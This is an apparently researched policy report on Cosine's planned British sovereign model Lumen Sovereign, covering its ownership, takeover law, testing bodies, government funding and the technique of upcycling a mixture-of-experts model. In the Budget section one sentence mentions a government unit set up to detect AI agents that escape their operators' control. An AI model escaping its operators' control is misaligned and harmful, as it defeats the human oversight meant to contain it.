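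Ownership of the weights and data also remains unclear. Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) says that Cosine "builds and owns its models", which suggests that it will own the main version of Lumen Sovereign. Customised versions are more complicated. If Babcock let Cosine train a copy on Babcock's submarine maintenance software, carefully chosen prompts might get the copy to reproduce parts of that software. Babcock would therefore want to keep the copy and stop Cosine from offering it to BAE, but Cosine would want its staff to use what they had learned on the next project.

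Cosine's *Terms and Conditions*, which cover its existing products, are a rough guide to where negotiations might start. They protect customers fairly well on data. Cosine promises to use a customer's data only to provide the product, though it may collect anonymised usage information to improve its products, and it claims no rights in the code its products write. The terms are weaker on almost everything else. Agreements run month by month, Cosine supplies its products "as is", and it limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees. A large bank or defence contractor would normally negotiate much stronger terms.

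Cosine's standard terms forbid customers to publish any statement about the products' performance, functionality or technical specifications. Software companies often use such clauses, called DeWitt clauses after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering tests of Oracle's database in the 1980s led Oracle to forbid publication of such results. If Cosine kept this clause for Lumen Sovereign, outsiders would find it harder to check the model, because a member that found it worse than a free alternative could not say so publicly.

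### Who owns Cosine

Alistair Pullen, Yang Li and Sam Stenner founded Cosine in 2022, according to The Next Web. Cosine's entry on the website of Y Combinator, the Californian start-up accelerator that backed it, lists only Pullen and Li as active founders. Pullen previously worked on Fancy, a delivery start-up that the American company Gopuff bought. Li was commercial director of Mobike, a Chinese bicycle-sharing company.

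Cosine has raised about $8 million from investors including the European venture capital firm Lakestar and two American firms, SOMA Capital and Gaingels. According to Startups Magazine, its advisers include Michael Seibel, who formerly ran Y Combinator's accelerator programme, and Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo. The $8 million is very little by the coalition's standards. BAE had sales of about £28 billion in 2024, or roughly $8 million every two hours. A small company can still build good software, but it has little money to fall back on if a training run fails or a large customer pays late.

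Cosine, whose legal name is Buildt AI Limited, is based in London but has an American parent. Its entry in the official British company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for BUILDT AI LIMITED (14547479)*, shows that Buildt Inc., a Delaware company, holds at least 75% of the votes and can appoint or remove the directors. Buildt Inc.'s listed address, 1209 Orange Street in Wilmington, is an agent's office that several hundred thousand companies use as their legal address, so it does not mean that anybody runs Cosine from Delaware.

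This structure is common among start-ups that have been through Y Combinator, which normally invests only in companies incorporated in the United States or a few other places. British founders who join often set up an American parent company and make their British company its subsidiary. The founders may well still control Buildt Inc., but Delaware does not publish lists of shareholders.

Cosine operates in Britain and has British founders, but an American company owns it, which contradicts some of what Cosine and the press have said. When Cosine received its government computing time in April, Pullen promised models "owned and controlled by the UK", and Tech.eu called Cosine's coding platform the only one of its kind "built, owned, and operated entirely in Britain".

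An American parent makes the CLOUD Act a concern if Cosine keeps a customer's files on its own or rented servers. Cosine's *Privacy* lists 17 technical partners with which the company may share personal information, nearly all of them American. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models for some of Cosine's features. An air-gapped installation sends nothing to Cosine or these partners, so Cosine would have no customer data to hand over. However, it would presumably keep its own copy of the model's weights, so it would still have those to hand over.

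The government does not seem to mind an American parent company. *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), a government article about another company that the Sovereign AI programme supports, says all the programme's start-ups are "firmly anchored in the UK" through their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of their staff. Cosine meets that standard easily. The standard makes sense as industrial policy, since the jobs and skills are in Britain, but a defence customer cannot tell from it who could sell the company.

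### How ministers could stop a takeover

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a purchase or attach conditions to it, whatever the buyer's nationality. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does specified work in one of 17 sensitive sectors. It must notify the government again before passing 50% and before reaching 75%. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to begin a full assessment, which can take another 75 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees.

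Cosine would probably fall under these rules. The Act's regulations define the AI sector rather narrowly, but they include AI for cybersecurity, a planned use of Lumen Sovereign. They also define the defence sector to include subcontractors that handle classified material, and Cosine says it already works with organisations involved in the nuclear deterrent.

The Act would also cover a takeover of the American parent, Buildt Inc., because the buyer would gain indirect control of Buildt AI Limited. A deal completed without the required approval is void in British law. A Delaware court might still treat the sale of American shares as valid, which could make it slow to undo. But ministers could forbid the new owner from directing the London company, where the staff work.

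Ministers can also review purchases that buyers don't have to report to the government. These include smaller stakes that bring real influence over a company, and purchases of assets such as software and trade secrets, which would probably include model weights. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Later that year they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in a semiconductor factory in Newport. The Act did not exist when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

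The most likely buyer of a British AI start-up is American, and ministers have usually approved American purchases, sometimes with conditions. Refusing one would also be awkward because the government depends on the US for chips and intelligence.

A foreign company could also acquire Cosine's staff and technology without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid for a licence to its models, leaving Inflection independent. Cosine is so small that losing a few people this way could matter more than a change of ownership. Ministers could probably review a similar licence, but the Act gives them no power to stop engineers from changing jobs.

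The government could get firmer control by becoming a shareholder. The investment arm of the Sovereign AI programme has an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round, according to Tech.eu. An ordinary minority stake would give the government information and perhaps a seat on the board. A golden share would give it more control, because it carries special powers however small the holding. The government's golden share in BAE protects rules that limit foreign shareholdings and require a British chief executive. Delaware companies can create shares with similar vetoes, so the government could ask for a say over any sale of Buildt Inc. or any transfer of the weights abroad. It could also make its investment conditional on Cosine moving the parent company to Britain.

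### Public bodies that could test the model

No British authority has to approve a language model before a company can sell it. The public body best equipped to test one is the AI Security Institute, which examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) suggests that the institute's directors have access to the top of government.

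The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot forbid a release. Cosine's announcements do not mention the institute. A test before release would be particularly useful for Lumen Sovereign, because Cosine wants to put the weights on customers' own machines. If OpenAI finds a fault in a model on its servers, it can fix it for every user at once. Cosine would have to prepare a new version, and each air-gapped site would have to carry it in, check it and install it, which might take some sites months. It would also be hard to recall a model that turned out to be dangerously good at attacking networks.

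The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is a member of the coalition. Hazell mentions its involvement but does not specify its role, and IT Brief UK does not list it among the signatories. Its researchers could design tests or examine the training data, but the institute is a research charity with no enforcement powers. If it helps to design the model, someone else should do the final evaluation, since researchers tend to judge their own work more leniently.

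### Duties on defence users

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. The ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow it for every stage of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement. They must assess the ethical risks, show that the system is reliable enough for its purpose and name the people responsible for it. Riskier systems need approval from someone more senior.

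JSP 936 is not an Act of Parliament and imposes no direct duties on Cosine. If the ministry bought Lumen Sovereign, it would have to write the necessary duties into the contract, such as handing over test results and records of the training data. Cosine would then be legally bound to comply, and the ministry could refuse to accept the model if the evidence was poor.

A contractor's own use of the model would often fall outside JSP 936. If a Babcock engineer uses Lumen Sovereign to summarise documents, Babcock's own policies apply. If the engineer uses it to write software for a submarine, the ministry's software safety standards apply through Babcock's contract, and Babcock would have to review and test the program as if a person had written it. These checks would catch many mistakes in the code but reveal little about the model itself, because it could make different mistakes the next time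 it is used.

### Duties on financial users

British regulators have direct powers over some technology suppliers to banks. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier has to test its resilience, manage its own suppliers and report serious incidents to the Bank of England and the financial regulators. These authorities can investigate the supplier, order changes and, as a last resort, restrict the services it provides to financial firms.

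These duties apply only after designation, and a model with no customers does not threaten financial stability. If HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and LSEG all came to rely on Lumen Sovereign, the Treasury would have more reason to consider designating Cosine. But a bank that runs the weights on its own machines could keep using the model if Cosine's systems failed, so Cosine might never become as critical as a large cloud company. A shared fault would be more worrying, because if the model missed one type of suspicious payment, all the banks using it could miss that type at the same time.

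A bank that relies on an outside supplier for an important service must already have contractual rights to inspect the supplier's work and a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting customers. The largest banks must also keep an inventory of their models and have each one tested independently by staff who did not build it. If Lumen Sovereign wrongly closed a money-laundering alert, the bank would be responsible to its regulator, even if Cosine was at fault.

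These may be the most useful binding checks on Lumen Sovereign. The banks have staff who can carry out the checks and a strong reason to do so, because regulators can fine the banks. Cosine's standard month-by-month terms would not satisfy a bank that needed an exit plan for an important service. The four financial members could therefore get better terms by asking for the same things, and smaller customers might benefit if Cosine offered those terms to everyone.

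### Sales in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that put models on the market there. A developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. A British developer must also appoint a representative in the EU. Cosine would be starting from somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model counts as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

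The most powerful models have extra duties, including tests for serious risks, reports of incidents and protection of the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Cosine's government grant gives it 500,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 × 10^9 seconds of work by one chip. At a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second, that comes to

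500,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations,

which is less than a fifth of the threshold, and real training runs well below the peak. The computing that went into the starting model could also count, so Lumen Sovereign could still cross the line if Cosine started from a very large model. The Commission can also place a model in the group because of its abilities.

These duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer or require it to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. No British body has such direct power over a general-purpose model, so the Commission could have the most legal power over Lumen Sovereign if Cosine sells it in the EU. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A version made for a navy could qualify, but the version Cosine sells to banks would not.

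### The call for public input

On 1 July 2026 Cosine used *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) to invite public comment on the model's design. It asked which tasks the model should do, where current models fall short, which tools it would need and which safety or governance requirements it should meet. It also asked for suggested datasets and tests. Anyone could reply, including people with no connection to the coalition.

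Cosine said the exercise would make the project transparent, but did not promise to publish the replies or explain how it would weigh them against the members' wishes. It does not appear to have published a summary of the replies by early December. Government departments normally publish what people told them in a consultation and what they will change as a result, but a private company has no duty to do so. The call could still have given Cosine useful ideas, especially about old programming languages and specialised work, but the public cannot tell whether any reply changed anything.

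### How a joint venture or a public laboratory would differ

In a joint venture, several companies own a new company together and agree which decisions must be unanimous. For example, BAE and Leonardo own the missile maker MBDA with Airbus. In 2025 they also set up Edgewing with a Japanese partner to design a fighter aircraft, and each of the three partners took a third of the shares. A public laboratory belongs to the state. One example is the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence took it back in 2021 from a group of companies led by the American arms maker Lockheed Martin.

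As far as outsiders can tell, Cosine alone decides when to release Lumen Sovereign. A coalition member can refuse to install it or leave the coalition, which would embarrass Cosine, but it cannot stop Cosine from selling the model to others. The owners of a joint venture could require their consent for every release. This would slow decisions, since one cautious bank could delay a version that the defence companies needed. With a public laboratory, a minister could delay a release or rush one out before an election.

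Under its standard terms, Cosine promises only to "endeavour to respond promptly" to support requests, and it may charge for unusual ones. A dissatisfied customer's "sole remedy" is to stop using the product. Customers may not modify the software, so even a contractor with good engineers would need permission to repair it. The owners of a joint venture could order its staff to fix a fault, as could a ministry with its own laboratory. A coalition member could get nearly as much control through a contract that sets repair deadlines and lets the customer retrain the model.

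The difference would be greatest if Cosine went bankrupt. *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty* (Giacomelli, 2026) argues that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind its public services. Having the weights on a customer's machine would provide some of that control, because they would keep working after Cosine closed. But the standard terms allow customers to use the products only while the agreement lasts, and let either side end it immediately if the other becomes insolvent. An administrator could sell the weights to another company to pay Cosine's creditors, and the buyer might offer a new licence at a higher price. Ministers could review the buyer under the 2021 Act, but they could not use it to make anyone keep supporting the model.

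A joint venture with rich owners would be less likely to run out of money, but the owners could still lose interest and close it. A public laboratory would last as long as ministers were willing to fund it.

Cosine's customers could protect themselves more cheaply through escrow, in which a supplier leaves a copy of its software with a neutral company that releases it to customers if the supplier fails. For Lumen Sovereign, the deposit would need to include the weights, training checkpoints, training code and as much of the data as the law allows, along with a licence to use and change them. Customers could then keep the model running, but they would have to hire people who could train the next version.

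## What the government pays for

The British government is supporting Lumen Sovereign with free time on Isambard-AI, but it has not announced a cash grant or an order for the finished product. The computing time comes from the Sovereign AI programme, a £500 million scheme that also buys shares in start-ups and awards them government contracts.

### How the Sovereign AI programme works

Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, launched the programme in April 2026. Its central unit acts as a venture capital fund within government, according to TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund* (2026). A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to grow enough to pay for the rest. In November 2025 the government appointed James Wise, a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton, to chair the unit. The Cabinet Office now announces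 its investments, and Kanishka Narayan speaks for it as minister for AI.

A start-up can receive either investment or computing time without the other. The unit favours investments in five fields: computing infrastructure, foundation models, health, scientific discovery, and testing AI for safety and reliability. The Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* offers £1 million to £10 million per company on ordinary market terms, though the website's search-engine description gives a maximum of £20 million. At £10 million each, the whole £500 million would buy 50 stakes.

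The Sovereign AI Fund's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a separate competition for computing time. Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in Britain. Assessors then consider how much the work matters to British capability, how good and ambitious it is, how the company could grow and whether it needs a lot of computing. Their priorities include new kinds of model and "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, so Cosine was a natural candidate. The published criteria do not mention British ownership, which may be why Cosine's American parent was no obstacle.

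Demand for computing time far exceeds supply. By June 2026 more than 200 start-ups had asked for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could provide about 47 million in a year if all 5,400 chips ran day and night. The fund doubled the computing time available to its start-ups that month but could still meet only part of the demand, since academic researchers use the same machine.

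The programme also pays for up to ten visas for research staff, with decisions within one working day, and funds datasets and automated laboratories that several companies can use. Applications for the first of these grants opened on 16 April and closed in June, according to CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026). In May the Sovereign AI Fund promised another £250 million of cloud credits for renting computing power, in *Investment beyond the cash* (2026). If companies spend the credits with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the programme will be paying for more American technology, even though it is meant to reduce dependence on it.

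The fund says it "isn't here to cover every layer of the AI stack". It first invested in Callosum, whose software lets different AI models work together across several types of chip (Bristows, *State capital meets supercomputing*). In November, the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Callosum and Fractile make products that foreign AI developers might one day need, so they fit Narayan's idea of strategic leverage better than Cosine does.

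### What Cosine received

Cosine was one of six start-ups that shared more than three million GPU-hours in April, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). Cosine's 500,000 hours were about an average share and half the maximum for one company. They are equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for a little less than four days. Scientific projects can get up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on the same machine through *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from UKRI, the national research funding agency.

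Startups Magazine values Cosine's award at "millions of pounds", which looks high. Companies have typically rented chips of this generation for about $2 to $4 an hour, which would make the award worth $1 million to $2 million. That is still a large sum for a company that has raised $8 million. As far as has been announced, Cosine must pay for staff, data and testing itself.

The award did not give the state any shares. The Sovereign AI Fund describes computing time as "non-equity" support, and its *Frequently asked questions* distinguish a "portfolio company", in which the fund has invested, from a "compute recipient". Cosine is a compute recipient. Neither side has announced that the fund has used its option to join Cosine's next funding round.

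The value of this option depends on its price, which is not public. A right to join a funding round usually lets the holder buy at the price other investors pay, whereas a warrant fixes the price in advance. With an ordinary right, the government would pay more for its shares if its own computing time had made Cosine more valuable. For example, £4 million would buy 13% of Cosine if the company were worth £30 million, but only 10% if a successful model raised its value to £40 million. A warrant fixed at the lower price would let the government share in that gain.

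The state gets a less direct return from the research and jobs that stay in Britain. Nobody has announced that Cosine must give the government a copy of the weights, a discount or a guaranteed right to use the model. Cosine could easily have promised any of these in April, when it badly needed the computing time, and the government will find them harder to obtain once the model exists. A copy of the weights with permission to retrain them would be worth more to the Ministry of Defence than a small shareholding, because the ministry would keep it if Cosine were sold or went bankrupt.

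The fund also hopes that its support will attract private money. It cites Investor Partnerships, an earlier programme at Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, in which £100 million of grants came with more than £1.25 billion of private investment. This is weak evidence that grants cause investment, because the programme works with private investors from the start and so helps companies that investors already like.

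### The £180 million procurement scheme

Many start-ups would rather have a customer than a grant, because an order brings in revenue and shows other buyers that the product works. But government buyers often ask for years of accounts, large cash reserves and a record of similar contracts, which a new company cannot have.

On 31 August 2026, John Healey, the Chancellor, launched a scheme to get round this, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Departments set a problem and companies propose solutions. The winners develop their technology under contract and test it in real conditions, and they can receive some of the money in advance. Only start-ups and small or medium-sized companies registered in Britain can apply. The first four problems concerned NHS productivity, the use of AI across the armed forces, the efficiency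 of public computing, and the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

The companies keep the intellectual property they create, such as the code and designs. This makes the contracts attractive to investors, since a company can sell the same product to a French hospital or the Norwegian navy. But taxpayers may pay twice, first to develop a product and then to buy it. Government research contracts often address this by giving departments a free licence to use the results, but ministers have not said whether these contracts include one.

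The scheme's budget had grown from £100 million to £180 million by 2 December, when the government announced its first two awards, a £3.1 million contract for Arondite and a £2 million contract for Doubleword. Together they use less than 3% of the budget. Cosine has not announced an award under the scheme, though its London company appears to qualify. A contract to supply Lumen Sovereign to a government department would test the model much better than more memoranda with large companies.

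### Doubleword's contract for open-weight models

Doubleword's 18-month contract is mainly about making existing open-weight models cheaper to run. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and for one user this takes longer than the arithmetic. If the chip handles 30 requests together, it can fetch many of the parameters once and use them for several requests. Software that groups requests well can therefore get far more work from the same chips, which makes each answer much cheaper. The Cabinet Office says Doubleword has already tripled this efficiency on Isambard-AI and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. Tripling a chip's output would cut the cost per token by two-thirds, so the new target presumably starts from the already more efficient system.

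If Doubleword spent all of the £2 million on renting chips at £2 an hour each, it could keep about 76 running for 18 months. That is enough to find out which tasks open-weight models do well and what they cost, but not to provide AI for the whole civil service.

If free models are good enough for most government work, departments will have less reason to pay for a British one such as Cosine's Lumen Sovereign. Doubleword's system could also run Lumen Sovereign if Cosine agreed to a licence, and officials could then compare it with the free models on the same machines. The government has in effect paid for a way to test whether a domestic model is worth buying, though it has not said that it will run that test.

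### The investment in Agon

The Sovereign AI Fund has also bought shares in Agon, a defence company set up to train and test AI for autonomous military systems. Its founders are Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, and Junaid Hussain, who had co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace. Testing a drone's software against jamming or a mass attack in the real world is slow and expensive. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield", a simulation in which developers can repeat such situations many times and see where their software fails.

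On 23 November the government announced that its Sovereign AI fund and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in technology with both civilian and military uses, had joined a $70 million funding round for Agon (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). The round valued Agon at $450 million. This was the first time the two funds had invested together.

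The government did not say how much either fund invested. An investment of £10 million (about $13 million) would give the Sovereign AI Fund about 3% of Agon, too little to decide who can buy the company. Most of the money came from other investors, including Lakestar, which has also invested in Cosine, and the American firms Lux Capital and XYZ.

Agon has a second office in Berlin, and Constant describes its purpose as building defence AI "in Europe, for Europe". Agon's idea of sovereignty is wider than Cosine's, which is about British control. Britain's defence ministry could benefit from either, but Agon also plans for customers in countries such as Germany or Poland.

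The state owns shares in Agon, unlike in Cosine, and will gain if the company succeeds. But the investment gives the armed forces no right to use Agon's software, so they will have to buy it like anyone else.

### How much of the money is new

The government has announced the same money for sovereign AI, up to £500 million, four times. It first promised the money in June 2025 and mentioned it again in early 2026 in a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*. The government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* then included the fund in a "record package" for AI and quantum computing, and Kendall launched it in April.

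Four days before the October Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £60 million for direct investment. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same £60 million on the day. The Cabinet Office later gave the total increase as £140 million. The other £80 million probably went to the procurement scheme, which grew by that amount, from £100 million to £180 million.

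| Item | Amount | First announced | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI programme | Up to £500m | June 2025 | Not in 2026 |
| Procurement scheme, original budget | £100m | August 2026 at the latest | Unclear; it may be part of the £500m |
| Addition for direct investment | £60m | October 2026 | Yes |
| Addition that probably went to procurement | £80m | October 2026 | Probably |
| Cosine's time on Isambard-AI | No cash | April 2026 | No; the machine already existed |

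The total is therefore £640 million if the original procurement budget came out of the £500 million, and £740 million if it did not. The cloud credits could add another £250 million, but the fund has not said which budget will pay for them.

The Budget's AI package was worth more than £700 million, most of it for protecting against AI rather than building it. The AI Security Institute received an extra £120 million, twice the increase for investing in companies, and a programme against biological threats received £165 million. Healey also set up a £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their operators' control.

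The Sovereign AI Fund says it wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Its £500 million is a serious amount for helping start-ups with chip designs or specialised software, but very little for competing with the largest developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in March 2025, about 60 times the size of the fund. Narayan expressed a more modest aim before the Budget, when he said Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". A country can reduce its reliance quite a lot without matching OpenAI.

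### The £20 billion letter

Cosine thinks the government should spend much more. On 28 September 2026 it published an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Narayan, asking for a five-year programme of computing, data centres, energy and procurement. According to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026), the signatories want AI treated as "strategic national infrastructure". They also want a ten-year cross-party strategy and, within 90 days (by 27 December), a plan setting out which capabilities Britain needs.

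The letter asks for at least £20 billion, but not all of it would be public spending, because the total combines public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). With co-investment, private companies pay part of the bill. A procurement guarantee is a promise to buy something in future, which helps a company borrow money to build it and costs the government nothing until it has to pay. If the government guaranteed £5 billion of purchases it would have made anyway, the extra cost would be small. Neither Koopman nor Woollacott gives a breakdown, so the taxpayers' share can't be calculated.

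Koopman and Woollacott name eight organisations whose executives signed: Cosine, BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos, Sopra Steria and PA Consulting. The first four are already working on Lumen Sovereign. The reporters do not name BAE, Babcock or the banks in the coalition, but both list only some of the signatories.

Nearly all the named organisations could expect to earn money from the programme. Cosine would benefit from the financial support the letter seeks for British-led models, and from faster urgent government purchases. BT sells networks, and HPE built Isambard-AI. Kainos, Sopra Steria and PA Consulting do a lot of technology work for government departments, which would need help to install and use the new systems. Ministers therefore have good reason to get the cost estimate from somebody else, although companies that build infrastructure know what it costs and their financial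 interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

Most of these organisations also have foreign owners. HPE is American, Sopra Steria is French, and the American engineering company Jacobs controls PA Consulting. Leonardo, Telefónica Tech and Cosine have foreign parents too. Only BT and Kainos have British parent companies. The signatories evidently do not think sovereign infrastructure has to come from British-owned suppliers.

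The £20 billion the letter seeks over five years is £4 billion a year, or a little over 5% of planned government spending on the armed forces. The full sum is about 30 times the total for the Sovereign AI programme. The government has separately promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, according to its *UK Compute Roadmap*, and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Together with the Sovereign AI programme, these commitments come to less than a fifth of what the letter seeks.

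£20 billion is not excessive by the standards of the largest AI companies, though. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. If all the money went on data centres, the British programme would buy about half a gigawatt, roughly 100 times the power of Isambard-AI. By Huang's estimate, Nvidia would receive more than half the money. The programme would give Britain much more computing capacity at home, but it would also increase the country's purchases from the United States.

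The government does not appear to have replied to the letter by early December. The Budget came a month after the letter, and the extra £140 million for the Sovereign AI programme is less than 1% of what the signatories wanted. Their request for a plan may do better, because a plan costs little and has support from people with less to gain commercially. Daws reports that the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, also wants one and warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer". UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, made a similar complaint two days before the Budget. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the government's AI schemes but said that "nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*).

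### A shared open-weight model

The Alan Turing Institute has people on both sides of the debate about how to build a British model. The institute belongs to Cosine's coalition, but its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a roadmap in November 2026 for a different project. This would be a pooled effort to build a medium-sized open-weight model, with the first version planned for late 2027. A month earlier, the institute's chief, George Williamson, had argued that Britain needs its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut off theirs (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

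An open-weight model would avoid several problems with Lumen Sovereign. Babcock, a hospital and a university could each download and adapt it without asking the developer. Outside researchers could test it and publish what they found. If the developer ran out of money, users could keep using the weights.

Openness has drawbacks too. Hostile governments and criminals could also download the model, and nobody could recall it. A free model earns no licence fees, so public bodies or companies would have to pay for every new version. British users would compare it with the free American and Chinese models that Doubleword can already supply. Its main advantages over them would be that Britain knew what had gone into it and had staff who could train the next one.

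The computing for one such model should be affordable. Meta used about seven million GPU-hours in 2024 to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek used about 2.8 million for its larger but more efficient V3. These runs would take roughly 54 and 22 days using all of Isambard-AI. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the Llama run would cost $14 million to $28 million, which the Sovereign AI programme could pay from its existing budget.

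These figures cover only the final training runs. A developer also has to pay for failed experiments, data and researchers, and a good model in late 2027 will probably need much more post-training than Llama 3.1 did. Getting time on the machine may be the greater difficulty. A seven-million-hour run would use more than twice the time that all six start-ups combined received in April, so ministers would have to choose between one shared model and a dozen smaller projects, including further versions of Lumen Sovereign.

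## How Lumen Sovereign is being built, and whether it can reach the frontier

Cosine plans to enlarge a mixture-of-experts model to a trillion parameters, continue training it on Isambard-AI and then teach it to carry out long programming jobs. Cosine outlined the method in its June announcement and added a timetable and most of the numbers in *The Sovereign Frontier Model*. It has not named the model it is enlarging, which matters because 500,000 GPU-hours are enough to improve a good model but too few to train a competitive one from scratch.

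### The published plan

Cosine set aside the spring of 2026 for pilot runs to choose the model's design. It began with what it calls a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture, presumably one that had already worked in a large model. It expected to settle on 192 to 256 experts, with the router picking six for each token. It planned to compare the candidates on their average error in predicting text, on software engineering tests and on long inputs, and to check that the router kept using all the experts.

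In the main enlargement, due in the third quarter, Cosine was to add experts and continue pre-training until it had an intermediate checkpoint with a trillion parameters, 49.2 billion of them active. These figures are consistent, since six experts out of 192 to 256 are 2% to 3% of the expert parameters, or about 23 to 31 billion. The other 18 to 26 billion active parameters would belong to the parts that process every token, such as the attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it. The model should accept about 256,000 tokens at once, roughly 190,000 English words, so it could read many files of a program at the same time.

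For post-training, Cosine will start with worked examples of programming jobs and then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at long tasks. The reinforcement learning will run asynchronously, with some chips generating new attempts while others update the model's parameters. Otherwise the quick attempts would have to wait for the slowest, which might take hours. The drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

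Cosine also plans a step it calls "lightweight instruction recovery". Continued pre-training on raw text tends to make a model worse at following instructions, and a fairly short round of training on examples can reverse this.

The timetable lists post-training only for coding, although Cosine said in June that two-thirds of the computing time would go on other work, such as investigating money-laundering alerts. Nvidia described the model that month as multimodal and able to handle data other than text and images, but the timetable does not cover this either. The banks in the coalition therefore know less than Babcock about what they will get.

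### How upcycling works

A large MoE is expensive to train because the chips have to hold all the experts, along with several extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters need about 16 terabytes, which would fill the fast memory of about 170 of Isambard-AI's chips before they processed any text. The chips also spend a lot of time sending tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert.

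Upcycling postpones these costs. A team at Amazon tested one version in *Expert Upcycling* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small MoE for most of the run, then copied its experts to make a larger model and finished the training with that.

Suppose each layer has 32 experts. The developer copies every expert once, making 64. The router uses a set of numbers for each expert to calculate how well that expert suits a token. Each copy gets the original's numbers plus a tiny random change, and the router still picks the same number of experts per token. The enlarged model performs almost exactly like the small one, and their average penalties differ by less than 0.01. An exact match is impossible because the router either picks an expert or doesn't, so even a tiny change can send a token to a different expert.

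At this point the model has far more parameters but has learned nothing new. During further training, the copies receive slightly different tokens, so the algorithm corrects them differently. This makes them suited to different tokens, and they diverge further.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let *T* be the number of training steps, *τ* the step at which the developer copies the experts, and *s* and *S* the seconds per step before and after. The run takes

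*τs* + (*T* − *τ*)*S*

seconds instead of *TS*. In the Amazon experiment *s* was about 2.2 and *S* about 4.2. Copying the experts two-thirds of the way through gives an average of about 2.9 seconds per step, 32% less than 4.2.

The upcycled model, with 13 billion parameters, performed about as well as a model that had 64 experts from the start, with an average penalty of 1.305 compared with 1.308. It used 27,888 GPU-hours instead of 41,328. A model that kept 32 experts throughout reached 1.339. If somebody else has already trained the small model, the developer only has to do the last part of the training, which saves about 67% of the GPU-hours.

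### When upcycling fails

Dwivedi and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far an upcycled model can fall behind one that was large from the start. One term raises the limit to account for the time spent training a model too small to learn everything the large one could. The other usually lowers it, because copied experts start much closer to good values than random ones do. The derivation assumes a much simpler mathematical problem than training a language model, so the team used it to predict which choices would help rather than to calculate an exact gap.

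The gain can disappear if the developer enlarges a poorly trained model, because its experts contain little worth copying. The developer also has to leave enough training time for the copies to specialise. The Amazon team scored the experts by how strongly the penalty depended on them and made more copies of the highest-scoring ones. When training time was short, this closed more than three times as much of the remaining gap as copying every expert equally. Cosine has a small budget for a very large model, so it would have good reason to try this.

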